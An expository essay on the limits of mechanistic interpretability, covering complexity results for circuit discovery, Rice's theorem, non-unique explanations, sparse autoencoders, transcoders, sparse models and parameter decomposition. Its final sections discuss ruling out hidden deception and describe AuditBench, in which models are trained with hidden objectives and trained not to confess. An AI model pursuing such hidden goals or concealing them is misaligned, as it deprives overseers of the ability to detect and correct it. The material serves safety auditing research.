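For many problems, a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method of finding one. These problems belong to a class called NP. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. A standard example is satisfiability, which asks whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for NP-complete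 problems, though nobody has proved it. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems.

Some other classes are useful for describing questions about networks:

- coNP contains questions such as "Does this hold for every input?", where a single counterexample is enough to show that the answer is no.
- Σ₂ᵖ contains questions such as "Is there a circuit that works for every input?", where even checking one candidate may require a long search.
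- #P contains questions about how many solutions there are.

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, proposed using these classes to compare how interpretable different kinds of model are. Their questions were about a model's inputs, not its internal circuits. One was how few features of an input are enough to determine the model's answer, whatever values the other features take. This can be computed in polynomial time for a single neuron that answers yes or no, but for networks with several layers the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which means it is among the hardest in that class.

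However, some questions are hard even for simple models. Counting exactly how many inputs a single neuron accepts is #P-complete. Someone can therefore understand a neuron's mechanism completely and still have no fast way to compute this count exactly, although random sampling gives a good estimate.

### Which questions about circuits are hard?

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, extended this approach to circuits inside multilayer perceptrons. They define a circuit as a subset of a network's neurons, and call it sufficient if it gives the same output as the whole network when all the other neurons are removed. A local circuit only has to do this for known inputs, while a global one has to do it for every possible input.

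| Question | Known inputs | Every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit with at most u neurons? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can removing at most u neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Can fixing at most u neurons at a given value change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Can copying the activations of at most u neurons from another input produce that input's output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
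| Do some u neurons or fewer overlap with every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Does the output stay the same if someone removes any u neurons from a given group? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| How many sufficient circuits are there? | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Which neurons respond to one set of inputs but not to another? | Polynomial time | Unknown |
| What is a sufficient circuit with at least one neuron it cannot lose? | Polynomial time | Unknown |

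The difference between the columns matters most for sufficient circuits. Anyone can check a candidate circuit on a known input by running it, but checking it on all inputs requires searching for a counterexample. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why researchers sometimes find circuits that match a network on the test data but not elsewhere.

Adolfi and colleagues also proved limits on approximate answers. For most of the hard questions, no fast method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or one as close to the smallest in proportion as a user might want. These limits also apply to methods that use randomness and occasionally fail. Like the other hardness results, they depend on widely believed assumptions about complexity classes.

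Some hard problems also become manageable when one quantity stays small. Adolfi and colleagues tried limiting a network's depth, its numbers of inputs and outputs, its largest weight and the size of the circuit, but finding a sufficient circuit stayed hard. A network with 10,000 neurons has about 3 × 10^33 sets of ten, and no known method avoids this kind of growth for every network. Limits help more with the question about removing neurons from a given group. For a group of 20 neurons and a known input, a program can try all of the roughly one million subsets.

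The last question in the table can be answered quickly. Suppose we number the neurons and keep only the first m. The circuit fails with no neurons and works with all of them, so a program can repeatedly test the midpoint and halve the range until it finds an m for which the first m neurons work but the first m − 1 do not. This takes about 14 tests for 10,000 neurons. The resulting circuit is sufficient and fails without neuron m, but many of its other neurons may be superfluous.

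Adolfi and colleagues argue that practical methods find circuits of this weaker kind. One popular method removes components one at a time, restoring any whose removal noticeably changes the behaviour. It runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems in general. This would explain why researchers find superfluous parts in many published circuits.

### What the worst case says about trained networks

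These hardness results concern the worst case, which includes networks designed to be difficult. ReLU neurons can compute AND, OR and NOT, so any logic puzzle can be written into a network's weights. Finding an input that makes the network output 1 then means solving the puzzle. For similar reasons, checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, as *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) notes. But a particular network can be much easier to analyse. The network that recognises a 1,000-bit password has 2^1000 possible inputs, yet anyone can read the password from the signs of its weights.

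Nobody knows which of these cases trained networks resemble more. Satisfiability solvers can quickly solve many large practical problems, and researchers could translate the NP-complete questions about circuits into satisfiability problems. Adolfi and colleagues say that trained networks might have structure that makes circuits easy to find, but that the evidence so far suggests otherwise, because existing methods often give unfaithful or needlessly large circuits. This evidence is indirect, since a poor method can fail on an easy problem.

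The results also do not limit how short an explanation can be. A ten-neuron circuit is short no matter how long it took to find, and others can use it without repeating the search. Adolfi and colleagues leave open whether the search would be easier if the circuit's output only had to approximate the network's.

### Circuits that come with a proof

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) used neural network verifiers to find circuits with guarantees. They joined each candidate circuit to the full network so that both received the same input. A verifier checked that the two outputs stayed within a fixed tolerance of each other for every small change to a set of test images, as well as for the images themselves.

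They compared this with an otherwise identical search that tested only sampled images. The components were neurons for the handwritten digits and larger units called convolutional filters for the other images.

| Images | Components in circuit (sampled / verified) | Sampled circuits that passed verification | Time (sampled / verified) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 / 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.2 seconds / 50 minutes |
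| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 12.6 / 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.3 seconds / 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28.9 / 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.1 seconds / 17 minutes |
| Runway images (TaxiNet) | 5.8 / 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 seconds / 3 minutes |

More than half of the sampled circuits failed on inputs close to the images on which they had seemed to work. Adding a few components prevented this, so guaranteeing that a circuit works near those images required much more computation but made the explanation only slightly longer. The guarantee covers only small regions around the chosen images, though, and current verifiers cannot handle the largest models.

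Hadad and colleagues also distinguish four meanings of "minimal". Suppose a network combines six components with XOR, which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. For inputs x and y, component 1 outputs y, components 2 and 3 output x, components 4 and 5 output x XOR y, and component 6 always outputs 0. The network therefore outputs y.

- A quasi-minimal circuit has at least one component it cannot lose. All six components together qualify, although component 6 does nothing.
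- A locally minimal circuit cannot lose any single component. Components 1, 2 and 3 qualify, but someone could remove 2 and 3 together.
- A subset-minimal circuit cannot lose any combination of components. Components 2 and 4 qualify.
- A cardinally minimal circuit is the smallest that works. Here it is component 1 alone.

A search that removes one component at a time may therefore stop too early. Hadad and colleagues proved that a single pass is enough for subset-minimality if adding components to a working circuit never breaks it. This property fails in the XOR example, where component 1 works alone but not together with component 2. Hadad and colleagues also give conditions on the verified regions under which the property holds.

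They can sometimes also prove that a circuit is the smallest possible. To do this, they look for small groups of components such that every working circuit must include at least one member of each group. If three of these groups share no components with one another, every working circuit needs at least three components. In some runs, the search found a circuit exactly as small as this lower bound allowed.

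Proving that an input is unnecessary is also hard. Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, studied when removing an input never changes a system's decisions. For a system described by a compact logical circuit, checking this for one input is coNP-complete, even if there are only two possible decisions.

Knowing the system's structure can make the check much easier. One of Simas's examples is a digit classifier that reads 16 blocks of an image, each with four possible values. On 510 test inputs, 11 blocks were enough to reproduce every decision, but covering all 4.3 billion possible inputs required 15. Simas did not have to try every input, because the classifier is a decision tree. Its branches divide the inputs into groups that each have a single decision, so comparing the groups is enough to check whether a set of blocks works for every input. Neural networks do not come with such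 a list, which is one argument for recording structure during training.

### Does Rice's theorem make the search impossible?

Some researchers argue that understanding a network is impossible, not just slow in the worst case, and they often cite a theorem that Henry Rice proved in 1953. Rice showed that if some programs have a property that depends only on what they do, such as never outputting 7, and others don't, no general method can decide for every program whether it has that property. The difficulty comes from programs that may run forever. A program might output 7 only after finishing a long search, and Alan Turing had already shown that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will finish.

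*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) concludes from Rice's theorem that no algorithm can decide for every AI model whether it satisfies a given condition on its inputs and outputs. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) draws a similar conclusion for systems that can carry out any computation.

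Fields and colleagues made a similar appeal to Rice's theorem, and the same reply applies. The theorem doesn't cover a fixed network with inputs of limited length and a limited number of steps, because trying every input would answer any question about its outputs, even if this is far too slow in practice.

In *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, Gurushankar and Grover (2021) require that anyone who understands a circuit be able to supply a program of limited length that finds the smallest set of interventions for any desired change in behaviour. They use Rice's theorem to prove that no method can produce such a program for every network, but the proof requires neurons that can take infinitely many values.

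Gurushankar and Grover show that if each neuron can take only finitely many values, the network is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of possible states. Every network on a real computer meets this condition. For example, the 16 hidden neurons of ARC's 432-weight network have 2^512 possible states if each activation is stored in 32 bits. A program could in principle compare two such networks on sequences of any length by working through every pair of states they can reach together. Rice's theorem therefore doesn't apply even to a recurrent network that reads endless input, as long as its memory is finite.

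A language model connected to unlimited memory, however, can run any program, so no general method can predict everything it might do over an unlimited time. Rice's theorem still does not cover a single run of the model with a limited prompt, and limiting the memory and the number of steps removes the obstacle for the whole system. Melo and colleagues similarly suggest requiring AI models to stop after a finite number of steps. They also propose building models from operations already proved safe. This is possible because Rice's theorem only rules out a method that works for every program, so proofs about particular programs are still possible.

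### Many circuits for the same behaviour

A network can have more than one explanation. The XOR example with six components has five subset-minimal circuits that compute y in different ways: component 1 alone, and the four pairs that combine component 2 or 3 with component 4 or 5.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested how common this is in trained networks small enough to enumerate candidate explanations. They divided existing methods into two strategies. In "where-then-what", researchers find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then work out what its parts compute. In "what-then-where", they start with a possible algorithm and look for parts of the network that might carry it out.

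Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons that computes the XOR of two inputs. A network could do this in more than one way. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then combine the results.

For the where-then-what strategy, Méloux and colleagues removed parts of the network and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then tried to interpret each neuron as a logic gate whose value matched the neuron's activations. They found 45,543 consistent interpretations, an average of about 536 per circuit. For the what-then-where strategy, they tested only two algorithms. Both matched the network perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways, meaning that every swap of activations had the effect the algorithm predicted.

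Larger networks had even more explanations. As the number of neurons in each hidden layer rose from two to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation.

These numbers probably exaggerate the problem for richer tasks. XOR has only four input combinations, apart from the small random changes that Méloux and colleagues added, so there is little evidence to rule out a wrong interpretation. When they trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell significantly as they added gates, up to four. But they also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

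Several working circuits can also be parts of one correct explanation. If a network does the same calculation twice, each copy may be enough on its own, and a complete explanation would describe both. Conflicting interpretations of the same neurons are harder to reconcile. In language models, the circuit a method finds can also change considerably when researchers only paraphrase the prompts. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports this problem and proposes guarantees that a circuit will stay stable when the examples change.

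Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could stop requiring a unique explanation and accept any that helps people predict or control the network. Physicists already use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Judging explanations by their usefulness may be enough for someone who wants to change a known behaviour, but it is riskier when predicting what the network will do on unfamiliar inputs, where explanations that agree on the test data may disagree.

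If uniqueness is important, the tests have to be stricter. Preferring the smallest circuit is not enough, because several may be equally small, and one extra neuron is a weak reason to reject an otherwise good explanation. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out, or to pass several kinds of test. Far fewer explanations would qualify if they had to reproduce every internal step than if they only had to identify a working circuit.

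### Mappings that can fit almost any algorithm

Even causal abstraction, the strictest of the three tests that Bereska and Gavves rank, can be too permissive. It requires the algorithm and the network to have the same counterfactual behaviour (*Causal Abstraction*, 2023). To test this, researchers first need a map from each of the algorithm's variables to the activations that represent it. A variable may be spread over many neurons, so they often train a reversible map that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates, some of which represent the variable. They then copy the values of these coordinates from one run of the network to another, convert the result back into activations and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

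Most researchers allow only linear maps, such as rotations, although the definition of causal abstraction does not require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without this restriction, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it, under a few assumptions. The set of possible inputs must be countable, as it is for texts, and different inputs must always produce different activations in every layer. Each layer must also be able to lead to every possible output, and the network must have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.

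The theorem holds because a sufficiently complicated map can work like a look-up table. Each input produces distinct activations, so the map can assign to every swap a set of activations that makes the rest of the network produce the required answer. The match then comes from the map and not from anything the network learned.

Sutter and colleagues showed this with language models from the Pythia family, which had between 31 million and 410 million weights. The models had to complete sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. When a small neural network served as the map, the algorithm matched untrained models of every size perfectly, even though their weights were random and they could not do the task. With a linear map, the match was close to perfect only for a fully trained model.

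The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can find it or that it works on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues studied a simpler task, one of the algorithms matched in only about half of the tests, whichever kind of map they used. They think the maps were too small.

Allowing only linear maps avoids trivial matches, but it can also miss real structure, such as the days of the week that some language models represent as points on a circle. Another option is to count the map as part of the explanation. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, an eight-layer map gave a nearly perfect match before training and at every stage of it, while maps with one or two layers matched perfectly only later in training. Adding the length of the map to the length of the algorithm would therefore favour the match with the trained model over the match with the untrained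 one. Researchers had already tried this kind of measure on probes, small models that predict a property from a network's activations, but they never agreed on how to weigh a probe's complexity against its accuracy. The same choice now affects causal abstraction.

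## How much do current approximate explanations of language models leave out?

Researchers who interpret large language models must also weigh simplicity against accuracy. Most of their methods rewrite a model's activations or weights as a combination of simpler parts and accept some error. The full list of parts is often longer than the model, and when the simplified version replaces the original activations or weights, the model predicts text noticeably worse.

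### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites activations

An autoencoder is a network that converts its input into an intermediate form and then tries to reconstruct the input from that form. Engineers have long used autoencoders for compression by making the intermediate form shorter than the input. A primer in *Position* (2025) explains that a sparse autoencoder can make the intermediate form longer than the input, but allows only a few of its entries to be nonzero at a time. If a language model stores "French" and "recipe" as overlapping patterns in a list of 4,096 activations, a sparse autoencoder could give each concept its own entry in a list of a million.

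The encoder turns an activation list x into a list of feature strengths z. The decoder has a fixed direction for each feature, and adds these directions in proportion to their strengths to produce a reconstruction x̂. In a common version, training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_M|)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity term, which penalises active features, and λ sets its weight. Without the sparsity term, an autoencoder with more entries than its input could copy the activations exactly without finding any features.

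The sparsity term also causes some error. Suppose an activation contains a single feature of strength s, whose direction has length 1. If the autoencoder gives it a strength of z, the objective is (s − z)² + λz, where λz is the sparsity term. This is smallest at z = s − λ/2, or at zero if s is less than λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a strength of 1 shrinks to 0.9, and a feature of strength 0.05 disappears. Some newer designs avoid the shrinkage by keeping a fixed number of the strongest features, but they still drop the weak ones.

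A dictionary's encoder and decoder each need one weight for every pair of a feature and an activation. A dictionary with a million features for a layer of width 4,096 therefore has about 8 billion weights, as many as all of Llama-3.1-8B. Dictionaries of this size for all 32 of that model's layers would have about 260 billion weights in total.

A larger dictionary usually reduces the error, but it doesn't necessarily explain more. Sharkey and colleagues point out that, in the limit, a dictionary could have a separate feature for every activation list in the data. It would have zero error with only one feature active at a time, but it would just be a list of examples.

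### Counting the dictionary and the activations in bits

*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) compares dictionaries of different sizes by the length of the message that would be needed to transmit a model's activations. The message contains the decoder, sent once, and the feature strengths for each token. An exact message would also have to include the remaining errors, but the method instead sets a maximum error and looks for the shortest message that stays within it. This applies the minimum description length principle, which prefers the explanation that takes the fewest bits in total.

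If k of D features are active and each strength takes B bits, the feature strengths for one token take at most about

k · (B + log2(D)) bits,

because the sender also has to say which features are active. For one layer of GPT-2, a published autoencoder has 25,000 features, of which 65 are active on average. At 7 bits per strength, that comes to 1,405 bits per token. Sending the layer's 768 activations directly at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. The decoder contains 19.2 million numbers, or about 134 million bits at this precision, so the autoencoder's message becomes the shorter one after about 34,000 tokens.

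At the other extreme, a dictionary could have one entry for every possible text of 128 tokens. Ayonrinde and colleagues calculate that this would take 13,993 bits per token, but they seem to have multiplied two numbers that their formula adds. Adding them gives about 2,006 bits, which is still more than 1,405, and the dictionary would need more than 10^601 entries.

Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison is slightly unfair, because the autoencoder captures only 93% of the variance in the activations. By a guarantee from information theory, the direct method could reach the same accuracy with at most ½ · log2(1/0.07), or about 1.9 bits per activation, if it used a suitable code that encodes many tokens together. That is 1,473 bits for all 768 activations, so the autoencoder's message is hardly shorter than an ordinary compressed one could be.

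The autoencoder's main advantage is therefore that people can read its message one feature at a time. This requires what Ayonrinde and colleagues call independent additivity, which means that the explanation of several features together should be roughly the sum of their separate explanations. If each feature's meaning depended on the others, a reader of the GPT-2 dictionary would have to consider more than 300 million pairs of features.

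Counting bits can also show when a dictionary has split a feature unnecessarily. Suppose features A and B are each present half the time, independently. A dictionary with an entry for each has one active feature on average and needs 2 bits per token to say which are present. Another dictionary has separate entries for "A only", "B only" and "both". It is sparser, with 0.75 active features on average, but it needs 2.43 bits if the sender encodes each entry separately. If A and B always occurred together, the second dictionary would need only 1 bit, and the split would be worthwhile.

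In a test on handwritten digits, Ayonrinde and colleagues compared autoencoders with the same reconstruction error. The sparsest ones had features that looked like whole digits from the dataset, while the least sparse had features that were small fragments and points. The autoencoder that gave the shortest description had intermediate sparsity, and its features were pen strokes that could appear in several different digits.

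### Performance with reconstructed activations

Researchers can measure what a dictionary leaves out by replacing a model's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions of them and seeing how much worse the model predicts text. Sharkey and colleagues describe two such experiments from 2024. GPT-4 with a dictionary of 16 million features inserted did only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. In the small version of GPT-2, performance fell by 10% with autoencoders trained on data for a particular task and by 40% with autoencoders trained on general text.

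A model improves quickly at the start of training and slowly at the end, so a small increase in its prediction error can cancel out a large share of the training. The 10% figure therefore does not mean that GPT-4 lost 90% of its abilities. But the experiment replaced the activations of only one layer.

Another 2024 study found that a simple linear formula could predict much of the errors' size and direction from the original activations. The errors therefore matter more than random noise would, because they show that the dictionaries were systematically missing some structure. Researchers often add an "error node" containing whatever the features failed to reconstruct, but this only records how much is missing.

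### Tracing a circuit through a replacement model

A sparse autoencoder shows which features are present in a layer, but not how the model computed them. To study that computation, researchers use transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature responds to the activations at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. The training objective again combines reconstruction error with a sparsity term.

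A cross-layer transcoder makes the circuits simpler but the dictionary much larger, because each feature needs a separate output direction for every layer it affects. With a million features at each layer of a network the size of Llama-3.1-8B, one would have about 2.3 trillion weights, almost 290 times as many as the network. Ameisen and colleagues used fewer features, up to 10 million in total for a small 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

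They then built a replacement model that uses the transcoder's features in place of the original neurons and keeps the original attention layers. The largest replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original answered correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text may be higher. Part of the disagreement arises because each layer receives slightly wrong activations from the layers before it, so errors build up, as they do in proofs about networks.

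To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add an error term at every layer to correct what the features got wrong, and they keep the attention patterns fixed at their values in the original run. This "local" replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original because of those corrections, so the match is not evidence that the features explain the output.

With attention fixed, one feature's effect on another is the first feature's activation multiplied by a constant weight. Each feature's input is then a simple sum, which the researchers draw as an attribution graph. In one example, the model is given the name of a fictional organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group, and the letter "N", and completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph shows three paths, one each from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path passes through features that promote that word's first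 letter in the right position, then reaches a feature for outputting "DAG".

The word "National" has almost no influence in this graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph cannot show. Attribution graphs show what information attention moves from one token to another, but not why the model moves it.

The graphs are also too large to read in full. About a hundred features are active for each token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Pruning with the default settings removes about 90% of the features and other nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour explained by 20%. A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. The researchers tested their interpretations by changing selected features in the original model, and the effects generally matched the graphs, with some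 deviations.

Researchers who used the method in 2025 judged that it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they said the share was hard to quantify. Each successful graph explains only one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues looked for mechanisms that apply to many prompts by examining the transcoder's weights directly, but interference between features often made the connections harder to interpret.

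### Networks trained with few connections

Another approach is to train a network that is easier to explain. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

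They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every other component was fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Performance on a task fell severely when they removed its circuit and kept the rest of the network.

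The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark. But the circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the explanation doesn't cover what the 32 outside the circuit do.

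Gao and colleagues used another circuit to predict a failure. The model determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. They reasoned that a long list would dilute this average and cause the model to close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The full network made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

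Gao and colleagues hand-picked the three circuits they studied for their apparent simplicity, and each took about a day of one researcher's work. Their sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers found it difficult to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect sparse models to match the most capable ordinary ones.

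For this reason, they also trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. They changed the sparse model's feature for the type of quotation mark and translated this change into the ordinary model, which then became much more likely to produce the other type of mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon.

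People can find small circuits in a network without understanding the whole network. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) looked for a single short description of what each weight is used for in a sparse transformer, which is designed to be easy to interpret. They found one for only 12% to 31% of the weights. Some of the others may have several uses, so it may still be possible to explain them.

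### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition looks for simple parts in the weights of an existing network, which is closer to the original aim of reverse engineering than describing the activations. The first version was impractical because it needed too much computation and was sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a more scalable version. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) introduced another, which can decompose a small language model with 67 million weights.

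The method writes each weight matrix W as a sum:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each part uv<sup>T</sup> measures how strongly the activations point in the direction v and adds the direction u to the output in proportion. Δ is whatever the parts leave over, so the parts and Δ always add up to the original matrix.

A second network estimates how much each part matters for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training favours decompositions in which few parts matter at a time and each part matters for few tokens. It also requires the model's output to stay nearly the same when the researchers weaken or remove the unimportant parts in any combination. They test random combinations and search for the ones that change the output most.

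Removing all the unimportant parts at once would be too weak a test. If two parts have large but opposite effects, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output, so both belong in the explanation. A decomposition could also pass the weaker test if it had a separate made-up part for every text in the training data, which would make it a look-up table with no information about the network's mechanism. Removing parts in different combinations exposes this, because leaving some of the made-up parts on ruins the output.

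The decomposition used about 10,000 of its 38,912 parts, and an average of 205 mattered for any one token. The 10,000 parts contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, depending on how many belong to the larger matrices. The matrices they describe contain 28 million weights, so the full decomposition is not clearly shorter than the network. The 205 parts for one token contain less than 0.8 million numbers, but finding out which parts matter requires running the original network first, because the second network, which identifies them, takes the original network's activations as input.

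The table below shows how well the model predicted text without Δ. The loss is lower when the model gives the correct next token a higher probability. The last column shows how much of the original training would produce a model with the same loss.

| Version of the model | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Less important parts weakened at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
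| Only parts with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only parts with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

An increase in loss from 2.71 to 2.94 means that the probability of the correct token is typically about 20% lower. The 11.8% in the last column is close to the 10% reported for GPT-4, although the GPT-4 experiment replaced only one layer and this one decomposed all the attention and neuron matrices. The comparison is also rough because the models differ so much in size.

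The parts seem to depend less on arbitrary choices than transcoder features do. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available parts from half to four times the original number, the decompositions always used between 6,500 and 7,000 parts (counted slightly differently from the figure above). By contrast, the number of transcoder features in use grew roughly in line with the size of the dictionary.

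Parameter decomposition also applies to attention, which is a gap in circuit tracing. In one layer, Bushnaq and colleagues found two parts that together direct attention to recent tokens. Their weights are spread over several attention heads, and removing their contribution sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended substantially to those tokens. Someone who studied each head separately could miss that the heads share a mechanism.

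Bushnaq and colleagues say their explanations are incomplete. They studied only a few behaviours, and their graphs show how strongly one part influences another but not the exact rule that connects them, so nobody could calculate the model's output from a graph alone. They also note that using few weights for each token is an imperfect measure of how simple the computation is, since a few parts might still interact in complicated ways.

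In a test, editing one part by hand made the model complete emoticons with the letter "o", but ordinary retraining on 947 examples had fewer side effects. The task had been chosen because only a few parts seemed to be involved in it.

### Why a small average error can hide a rare behaviour

As with the password network, an explanation can miss a rare behaviour with almost no effect on the average loss. Suppose a network does something dangerous on one token in a million, and an explanation misses this completely, assigning a probability of 1 in 50,000 to what the network does there. This adds about 10.8 to the loss on that token but only 0.00001 to the average. The smallest gap in the table above, between 2.71 and 2.72, is about a thousand times larger.

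Including a rare feature in a dictionary also does little to reduce the training error. Omitting a feature of strength 1 that appears once in a million tokens adds one millionth to the average squared error. Omitting a feature a tenth as strong that appears on 1% of tokens adds 100 times as much. A dictionary with room for only one will therefore usually include the weaker but more common feature, even if the rare one has far more serious consequences.

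Searching for the worst case reveals problems that don't show up in the average. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the most harmful way to weaken supposedly unimportant parts, measuring harm by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original predictions and the new ones. The result depended heavily on how long they searched.

| Steps in the search | Divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
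| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave every token the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, so the combinations found by the longest searches make the predictions far worse than uniform guessing. In their announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers say such searches seemed important for identifying which parts matter. They think this casts some doubt on the partial networks that other methods find.

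The searches change the original model's weights as well as looking for weaknesses, so these results don't show that the model has a dangerous hidden behaviour. Bushnaq and colleagues also argue that complete robustness may be too strict a requirement. Even parts that do nothing useful on a given token produce a little noise, and a search can find an unusual combination in which the noise adds up. Including all these parts would make the explanation much longer and improve its predictions only in extremely rare cases. The researchers consider the shorter explanation a good compromise for most purposes, but don't know how much robustness is enough.

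A dictionary's omissions also depend on the text it was trained on. Sharkey and colleagues describe autoencoders that generally lacked good features for refusing harmful requests when trained on ordinary text, but had them when trained on conversations. A low error on ordinary text would not have revealed the omission. The researchers could choose better training data because they knew which behaviour to look for and had conversations that contained it. They could not do this for a behaviour they did not know about.

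## Which goals can be reached without a complete explanation?

People want to explain neural networks for at least six purposes: to find a flaw, to explain one output, to monitor for a known property, to change a behaviour, to predict behaviour on new inputs, and to guarantee that something such as hidden deception is absent. Only some of these require an account of the whole network. A researcher who finds one input on which a language model gives harmful advice has found a flaw, whatever the rest of the network does. But a researcher who wants to rule out a dangerous behaviour has a serious problem if they don't know what their explanation leaves out.

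### Finding a behaviour and ruling it out

One example is enough to prove that a network sometimes does X, and to refute the claim that it never does. Proving that it never does X requires ruling out X for every possible input, so testing only some of them isn't enough. For example, anyone who knows the password can show in a single run that the password network sometimes outputs 1. Proving that another network of this kind never outputs 1 requires accounting for all 2^1000 inputs.

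An analysis can account for every input without explaining every part of the network. As in the proofs about group-operation networks, it is enough to show that whatever the explanation leaves out cannot overturn the safe answer on any input, not just on average.

Claims about mechanisms are harder to establish than claims about outputs. Anyone can read a harmful answer, but a claim that a network contains a mechanism for deceiving people depends on interpreting its activations correctly. A claim that it contains no such mechanism also needs a definition that covers every form of deception. A detector that recognises only explicit plans to lie would miss a model that deceives people without making such plans.

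Some goals combine both kinds of claim. An explanation of one output identifies the paths that produced it and implies that nothing else contributed much, though only for that input. To change a behaviour safely, someone has to find a part of the network that controls it and show that altering this part has no serious side effects.

A guarantee can also come from outside the network. If a separate program deletes every digit from a model's answers, users will never see a digit, whatever the model computes. No such filter exists for deception, because a deceptive answer can consist of the same words as an honest one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also point out that an explanation of a model may not explain the larger system it belongs to. For instance, several interacting models may behave in ways that nobody could work out by studying each one separately.

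### Searching for a planted flaw

Researchers can test how well partial knowledge reveals flaws by planting a flaw in a model and asking others to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a 2025 audit, three of four teams discovered the hidden objective that a language model had been trained to pursue. Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind considers this good work but notes that the teams received a dataset with some obviously suspicious training documents, so some of the solutions amounted to an elaborate text search.

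People can take part in such a test only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor. They made 56 models to audit by planting 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, using two training methods, and then training each copy in one of two ways not to confess. One behaviour is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Another is giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally.

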